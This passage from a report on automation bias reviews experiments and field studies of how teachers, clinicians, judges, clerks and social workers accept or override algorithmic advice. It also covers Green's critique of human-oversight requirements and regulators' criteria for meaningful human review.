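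Some later medical experiments found much larger effects. Romeo and Conti describe one from 2018 in which 30 doctors read heart traces, sometimes with a computer's diagnosis beside them. When the computer's diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists) and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. These figures look worse than the earlier ones partly because they cover only cases where the computer was wrong.

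### Pathologists and cadets who judged first

Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI model's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one method of DNA sequencing needs.

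The participants made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of these, they moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI, giving up a right answer 38 times and correcting a wrong one 29 times.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include all the estimates for which the AI was right, so the rate of harmful switching, as defined above, must have been higher. If, for example, the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong in 140 cases, the rate would be 27%. However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI's advice. Few people give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

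The AI also made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the same advice moved more estimates to the wrong side of the cutoff than to the right side. An organisation that uses a pass mark or other cutoff should therefore check for errors near it, because average accuracy can hide them.

On average, participants gave the AI's estimate about as much weight as their own (0.51 on a version of the weight of advice measure). Rosbach and colleagues treat this as a moderate bias towards the AI's estimate. People usually move about 30% of the way towards advice, but the researchers also cite work suggesting that moving about halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and well intentioned. Participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less than when it was good, and this is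 stronger evidence of bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from the nine-country survey behind Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

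In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice and the public did so in 9.0%. About half of those trials had right advice, so these figures, like the 7% in pathology, understate how often people switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates rose to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These estimates probably still understate the rate of harmful switching, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong.

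The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching was probably sensible. But the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also mostly men, all attended one American academy, and took part three years after the public. One result does suggest that the cadets used good judgement. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

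### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People also accept wrong advice from other people, so an experiment needs a human adviser for comparison to show whether AI makes the problem worse. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made this comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's five answers, a checklist showing which were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. The mark was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for a pupil with four right answers who deserved 8, or too lenient, for a pupil with one right answer who deserved 2.

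The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be 3 points away. The average distances were:

| Suggested mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI stayed further from the fair mark. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, Goulas and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The 22% in press reports comes from this adjusted estimate.

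When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The adjusted estimate was −0.11 points (confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). This interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this half of the experiment cannot rule one out. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

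Reports disagree about how teachers responded to lenient marks. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers rejected the AI's lenient marks and returned them to the fair level, but those teachers' marks were still 1.81 points from that level on average. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says that teachers corrected lenient marks at similar rates whatever the source, which is closer to the data.

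The errors that remained under both labels matter more than the difference between the labels. The teachers had the right answer on a checklist in front of them, yet on average they removed only between a third and just over half of the error. They were also further from the fair mark after lenient suggestions than after harsh ones, so they were not simply better at catching generous marks. Some of the remaining error may not come from the suggestion, since some teachers might give work with four right answers a 7 anyway. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so it shows what the AI label adds but not how strongly a suggested mark of any kind influences teachers' marks.

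Megalokonomou's explanation, quoted by Monash Business School, is that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. They also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks.

### Effort and the difficulty of checking

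*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, reports an annotation experiment that shows how much depends on the work of checking. The 2,784 participants, recruited in the United States through an online platform, checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

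Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). After Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, there was no clear difference in accuracy.

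So the extra effort made people less willing to object, whether or not they had good reason to. Many organisations ask for a written explanation only when the reviewer disagrees with the system, which could discourage justified overrides as well as careless ones.

The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In recruitment, a reviewer might similarly notice that a tool has the wrong dates for someone's last job but miss that it has misapplied a selection criterion.

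As in the teacher experiment, no comparison group worked without suggestions. Many people might have misunderstood the rules on their own, so the 69% who accepted those errors did not necessarily all do so because of automation bias, although the wrong decision would be the same for the person affected.

Romeo and Conti also conclude that people are more likely to accept wrong advice when it is hard to verify. In one experiment they describe, 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Participants who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling them that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect. A bonus did not help in the annotation experiment either, though it was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%. Both results give organisations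 reason to doubt that reviewers will be careful just because their names are on the decision.

### Time pressure

The pathologists judged half the images with a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 out of 280 estimates each. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The pathologists also gave the AI's estimates slightly more weight under time pressure, 0.54 compared with 0.48. With only 19 harmful switches in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in frequency.

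Other experiments suggest that how much people rely on AI advice depends on when they have time to think. In one that Romeo and Conti describe, participants with less time to make a final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, while those who had longer to study the case before seeing the suggestion trusted their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task, where people resisted the AI's suggestions even when they had little time.

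A countdown only roughly imitates time pressure at work. Most reviewers are short of time because they have too many cases, so they can hurry through some and spend longer on others.

### Expertise and confidence

Romeo and Conti consider professional experience the most important protection against automation bias, but it is far from complete. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, the least experienced were right 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each drop comes from losing the AI's help on difficult images.

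Less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a wrong warning, which is an error of commission. Errors of omission, in which the radiologist overlooks something the system also missed, were similarly common at every level of experience. An organisation should therefore not expect seniority alone to enable staff to find the cases its system has missed.

Specific training, as well as general experience, seems to help. Among 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with an AI system, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with its mistakes. But in the teacher experiment, the AI label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate, those under 51, those who taught humanities and those who felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. A postgraduate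 degree is also different from practice at the task under review.

In the pathology study, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. When they were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates, they had relied on it more. Their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when they had the AI's help. A reviewer's confidence in a decision is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has checked it, because some of that confidence may come from the AI.

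### Attitudes to AI and knowledge of it

In the annotation experiment, people who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues surveyed these attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped the answers. But fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better at checking.

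The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils and inclined to think it ethically unacceptable, yet they deferred more to a harsh mark when it was labelled as coming from AI. In another experiment, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Asking staff whether they trust a system is therefore a weak test of whether they will follow its mistakes.

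*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* found that people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make staff trust it more without making them better at judging its output.

Knowing that a tool makes mistakes may not stop reviewers from accepting its wrong advice. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* points out that a result such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise and authoritative even to teachers who know that AI detectors are fallible. The number can shape a teacher's view of an essay before they have read it properly.

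### When people reject good advice

Reviewers also make mistakes by ignoring correct advice. The matching measure is the share of cases in which someone was wrong at first, received correct advice and did not take it. The recruiter in the earlier example did this in 16 out of 40 cases, or 40%, compared with a 20% rate of harmful switching. Ignoring correct advice also caused more errors in total.

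Rejecting correct advice can have very serious consequences. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it did better than humans overall. A reviewer who has caught one mistake may therefore start to override a tool too often. In the annotation experiment, however, participants who saw three wrong figures at the start treated the later ones much like participants who had seen three right ones.

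Reviewers can reject correct advice without being averse to algorithms. In the annotation experiment, one figure was correct for a technical reason that few participants understood, and only 21% accepted it. Participants would probably have rejected the same figure from a colleague. To show aversion to algorithms in particular, researchers need to compare how people respond to identical advice from a human and from a machine.

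The cadet experiment shows how easily algorithm aversion can be overstated. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in about 45% of all the easier trials with AI advice in both groups, far above their figures for automation bias. The advice was right in only about half of those trials, so taken literally, the figure would mean that participants rejected about nine out of ten pieces of right advice. More likely, the count includes many people whose first answer was already right and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

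The same reviewer can also over-rely on a system in some cases and ignore it in others. Romeo and Conti describe three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on decisions about teachers' jobs, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants showed no general tendency to follow the algorithm, but they were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype. They were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a teacher with a Dutch name and a similar score. A study of 124 police officers and another of mental health diagnosis also found that people mainly accepted advice that matched what they already thought.

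These results seriously challenge the idea that people simply defer to machines. Romeo and Conti reply that the results do not explain why people sometimes follow wrong advice from a system they say they distrust, as the radiologists did. Both deference and selective agreement could occur. For someone facing dismissal, selective agreement may be worse, because the reviewer adds their own bias while the process appears to have an independent check.

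### From short online tasks to professional work

An organisation cannot infer from any of these rates how often its own reviewers accept wrong output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes research on automation bias in human–AI interaction as still emerging, and the causes of the bias and its remedies as uncertain. Even a precise estimate from one experiment would depend on details of the task that rarely match real work.

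An important difference between experiments and work is how often the system is wrong. Researchers need plenty of errors to study, so four of the last seven figures in the annotation experiment were wrong, and so was about half of the advice to the cadets. A commercial tool might be wrong in one case out of 20. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, reviewers at work could be worse at catching errors than participants who see one every minute or two.

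The participants also often differ from the people who review such decisions in practice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people recruited online in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with wrong advice from an AI. The researchers modelled the task on a system that Spanish officials use, and acknowledged that officials would have been a more realistic sample. Professionals may do better because they know the work, and the wound care study supports this, but the radiologists and teachers still accepted many mistakes.

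Real cases are also harder to check. The teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, which they wouldn't have for an essay. Megalokonomou told Dolan that real marking is more complex and involves repeated use of AI tools over time. More ambiguity could make teachers rely on the suggested mark or prompt them to think for themselves. A reviewer at work may have useful information that no experiment provides, such as knowledge of a pupil built up over years, or may have only the score.

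The teachers' marks affected no real pupil, and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. People deciding someone's actual grade or job may take more care, and so accept wrong advice less often. But they may also be more afraid than anonymous survey participants of overriding a system that later proves right, which could lead them to accept wrong advice more often.

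Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while a reviewer may use the same system for years. Over that time, reviewers could learn where the system tends to fail, or they could lose some of the skill they need to judge a case without it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* describes a study from that report in which clinicians' tumour detection rate during colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. If recruiters or teachers lose skill in the same way, experiments with new users will overestimate how well those users can check the tool a year later.

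## What reviewers change in real services, and whom it helps

Staff who use AI tools disagree with them at very different rates. Polish job centre clerks changed fewer than one result in 100, while bail judges in one American city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain someone. Neither figure measures whether the decisions got better. Studies that measured outcomes found a benefit in one child protection service, no effect in one court, and worse decisions from most judges in another.

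### A child protection trial in Colorado

The best evidence that staff can do better with a tool comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied how social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five discuss each report and send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

From November 2020 to March 2022, random assignment determined whether a team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a family. The score estimated how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past records and did not use the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud.

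The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams had access to the score later averaged 0.13 hospital admissions for injuries, compared with 0.17 for the others, a difference of 21%. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

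The teams got this result without following the score closely. High-scoring children were hardly more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones. The teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, but they chose different families. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when they had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

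Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new report fitted into it. Meeting notes support this, because teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. Some of the benefit could also have come from seeing any score at all, if it reminded teams to look at the history. An override rate would not have measured the improvement, because the tool gave no recommendation to override.

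The trial took place in one county, and hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment. The trial found no clear effect on how often people reported the same children again, and it was too small to detect even a large change in how many children went into care.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an applicant can lose a university place because of an arbitrary choice between two models. Admissions officers at a selective US university read 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 round, each shown with a model's score from 1 to 10. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the officer saw.

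The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, so many people got a better or worse score by luck. On average, even large differences between the models' scores did not meaningfully change an applicant's chance of admission.

This result is reassuring about arbitrary scores, but it is weak evidence that the officers caught mistakes. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, every officer saw a score of some kind, and officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. The university also never used the score as a cutoff, so an employer whose recruiters open only high-scoring files has no reason to expect the same outcome.

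Lee and colleagues describe a related trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used an algorithm to help decide which students to contact. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar child protection tool since 2016. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Staff who screen calls to the county's hotline use the score alongside other information.

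For a time, a software fault fed some of the data into the model incorrectly, and the screeners saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied these errors and found that the tool had changed how screeners made decisions, but that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Lee and colleagues note that this held even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

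The screeners may not have realised the software was faulty. If a caller described something alarming and the score was low, a screener could reasonably investigate without asking why the score didn't match the call. That protects the child, but the fault remains for later families.

Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if a tool failed badly. Reviewers could still have followed many of the wrong scores, even though they followed them less often than the right ones.

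### Job centres in Poland

Polish clerks could also reject a result, but they almost never did. In 2014 the government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the system used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and interview answers. About two thirds of people went into the second group, which got most of the resources. About 30% went into the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice.

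Early statistics indicate that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Most of them lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned it.

The override rate probably understates the clerks' influence. During the interview, a clerk had to match each person's answers to options on a list, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different result could pick a different option without recording an override. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment, and some clerks adjusted the outcome to suit the unemployed person.

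Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third group. They had no right to challenge the result or demand human intervention. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data the system used, and the government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

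*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology all affected how the clerks oversaw it, so automation bias may not fully explain their behaviour. The study argues that research has concentrated too much on the limits of individual reviewers.

### Bail judges in one American city

Judges override risk scores much more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

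It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because a detained defendant never gets the chance to show that release would have been safe. The researchers made use of the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Judges who released nearly everyone provided an estimate of what would have happened to the people whom stricter judges detained. The researchers could then compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

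effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share of people

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's discretion raised the rate from 17.5% to 20%. The comparison keeps the number of releases the same, so it does not penalise a judge for being lenient or strict.

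On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. But they seem to have made better use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

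These judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the results may not apply to careful review. The analysis also assumes that the judges aimed only to prevent misconduct, as the law there required, but they may have had other aims. Arrests also depend partly on where the police are looking.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

In the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, researchers in Wisconsin gave the court a Public Safety Assessment score in some cases and withheld it in others. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases with a score. But across the trial's 1,891 cases, the score made no significant difference to how often the court was too lenient or too strict. Many of the matching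 decisions would have been the same without the score.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also estimated from the trial that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made cash bail decisions worse.

This seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool beat most judges. The tools and judges were different, and so were the methods of comparison. The Wisconsin analysis penalized the score for recommending cash bail for people who did not need it, which it did too often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removes that kind of error. A tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them.

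Grimon and Mills point out that the Wisconsin trial involved only one judge. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second trial of the same score, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone. Even a larger trial may not predict the effect of adopting a tool everywhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that judges' responses depend on their workload, their trust in the tool and the share of their cases that come with a score.

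### Blame and attention

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. The economist Albright studied a reform in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if the defendant later offended. The Polish clerks, who feared their supervisors, had the same incentive to avoid blame.

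When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as evidence against automation bias in courts and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

There is less evidence from recruitment. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality. Those with a low-quality tool learned to work with it better and improved their performance, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the improvement. Recruiters may therefore check a better tool less carefully.

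### Whose cases get corrected

Reviewers may also correct mistakes more for some groups than for others. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term for the harsher treatment of teachers with Moroccan-sounding names, described earlier.

The effect was about the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. It did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were Dutch civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean that selective adherence can be avoided.

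Court records show similar patterns. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to replace a recommendation with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite. In Virginia, when judges departed from the recommended sentence, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. The judges could have been responding to facts missing from the data, but a good score may help a defendant less if the judge already assumes the defendant is high-risk.

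Green and Chen (2019) tested this with members of the public, who predicted whether defendants would offend or miss court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw risk scores made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but were still less accurate than the scores alone. The scores reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. But participants responded to them in ways that raised predicted risk for Black defendants relative to white ones, an effect Green and Chen called "disparate interactions". Testing a tool for bias is therefore not enough, because bias can enter when people use it.

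A biased tool can also bias reviewers who showed no bias without it. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in 2025 with 528 people, who chose which of several equally qualified men of different races to interview for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. With biased advice, they favoured whichever group the advice favoured. When the bias was severe, they followed the advice about 90% of the time. The advice was simulated and nobody's job was at stake, but recruiters who treat applicants fairly on their own may not do so when given biased advice.

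Reviewers have also reduced the racial gaps that a tool alone would have produced. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny screeners' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. Following the tool would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, and the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. Other research found that the county's gap did not change after the tool was introduced. The screeners therefore seem to have kept the tool from widening the existing disparity, but not to have reduced it. The smaller gap also does not prove that they chose the right families to investigate.

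In Colorado, teams working without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. With the score, the difference largely disappeared, but only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain. The social workers also corrected the score, investigating fewer Hispanic and low-income families than a rule of investigating the highest scores would have.

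### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop treating human review as the main protection against bad algorithms. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe such review. The argument has two steps:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they can't.
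2. The policies therefore make flawed tools look safe. Agencies and vendors can adopt a tool they could not otherwise justify, and when it causes harm they can blame the reviewer.

Poland fits both steps well. The clerks had the final say on paper, and they approved about 99% of the results. It took campaigners, auditors, the human rights commissioner and a court to expose the system's faults and end it. Green's explanation for such failures is partly practical. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

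Human review sometimes improves decisions. The Allegheny screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, the Colorado teams found more injured children, and one judge in ten beat the bail tool. But these people had useful information that the tools lacked, and a law that only requires "a human in the loop" doesn't give reviewers that information.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi raise a different objection, that judges do not seem to rely on scores too much. This answers the worry about rubber-stamping, but it does not show that human oversight improves decisions. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city readily disagreed with the tool, and their decisions were worse as a result.

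The second step is harder to test because it requires finding out whether an agency that could not promise human review would have rejected the tool. None of these field studies examines that. Still, agencies have an obvious incentive to add a reviewer, because doing so is usually cheaper than fixing a tool and, as earlier sections explained, can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

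### Three replies to Green

One response is to give reviewers a job they can do. Grimon and Mills suggest that the Colorado tool worked partly because it left out the current allegation, so the social workers knew they had something to add. The county also trained them with examples in which the score should not determine the decision, and the social workers made decisions as a team. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not vary these features, so it cannot show which of them mattered, or whether copying the team meetings alone would achieve anything.

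Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would put the burden on the agency rather than on a clerk with a queue of cases.

Good evidence is hard to gather. The Colorado trial needed 17 months, thousands of children and access to hospital records across the state, and it still left its effect on Black children uncertain. A single school or a small employer could not run a similar trial. Evidence from elsewhere would help, but the bail studies show how much results can differ between two courts. A realistic version of Green's rule would require more proof when the possible harm is greater, and accept a smaller local test when a tool only suggests who might like extra tutoring.

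The most radical response is to automate the decision without a reviewer and give people a strong right of appeal. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating bail decisions in the city they studied would substantially reduce misconduct without detaining more people. If most overrides do harm, requiring a judge's approval leads to worse outcomes. But the city would lose the contribution of its best judges, and it could not easily keep only them as reviewers, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

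Automation would not have improved decisions everywhere, and in Wisconsin it would have made bail decisions worse. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills compared the teams that had the score with a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the rule, it did no better than the teams.

Appeals would also leave some mistakes uncorrected. Allegheny County does not allow families to see their scores, according to the Pulitzer Center. A county could change that policy, but an appeal would still be unlikely when a tool wrongly gives an abused child a low score and nobody visits. The parents have no reason to complain, and the child probably doesn't know that anyone made a decision.

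## Choosing reviewers and giving them authority, information and time

An organisation can satisfy a rule that requires only "a human in the loop" by appointing someone who cannot open the file, overrule the system or spend more than a minute on a case. The ICO's draft guidance goes further and lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement, which the reviewer should apply to every decision about a person. The list is not exhaustive. It may also change, because the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

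In the table, the first column paraphrases the ICO's criteria. The other columns show what each one implies for the reviewer's job.

| The reviewer should | What the job needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can change the outcome | A system that holds its result until the review is finished | Rejection emails that go out before the review |
| Be able to influence the outcome | A simple way to enter a different result or correct wrong data | Staff who notice a mistake but don't know how to change it |
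| Have discretion and authority to alter it | Written permission to override, and no penalty for using it | Targets that punish disagreement, or a boss who sponsored the tool |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Skill in the decision itself and practice with the tool's known mistakes | Reviewers who cannot describe a typical mistake |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | The original file, and time to read it | A screen that shows only a score, or files that nobody opens |

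### Review before the decision takes effect

Review must happen before a decision takes effect. Uber's automatic suspensions did not meet this requirement, because drivers lost access to work before anyone could review their cases.

Every decision needs its own review, so spot checks do not count. By checking a sample of rejections, an employer may find that the tool often marks people down for career breaks, and can then fix the tool. But the employer cannot tell from the sample whether a particular applicant outside it deserved an interview.

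Work at the design stage does not count either. A recruiter who chooses the weights for a "fit" score influences every result without seeing any of the applicants. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, gives examples of errors a system can make in individual cases. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. Someone looking at the case could quickly recognise either problem. The regulator published its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

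### The power to change a result

The second and third criteria sound alike, but a reviewer can meet one and fail the other. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who receives an alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system. This manager may have full authority and still be unable to correct the record.

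The Polish job centre clerks, by contrast, could already change a result, so a better override button would not have helped them much. But their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer, who had helped design the tool, warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

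EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends stating in the task description that the reviewer may override the system. It also recommends that people who supervise the whole system have the power to pause it, without reprisal, if they suspect a general fault.

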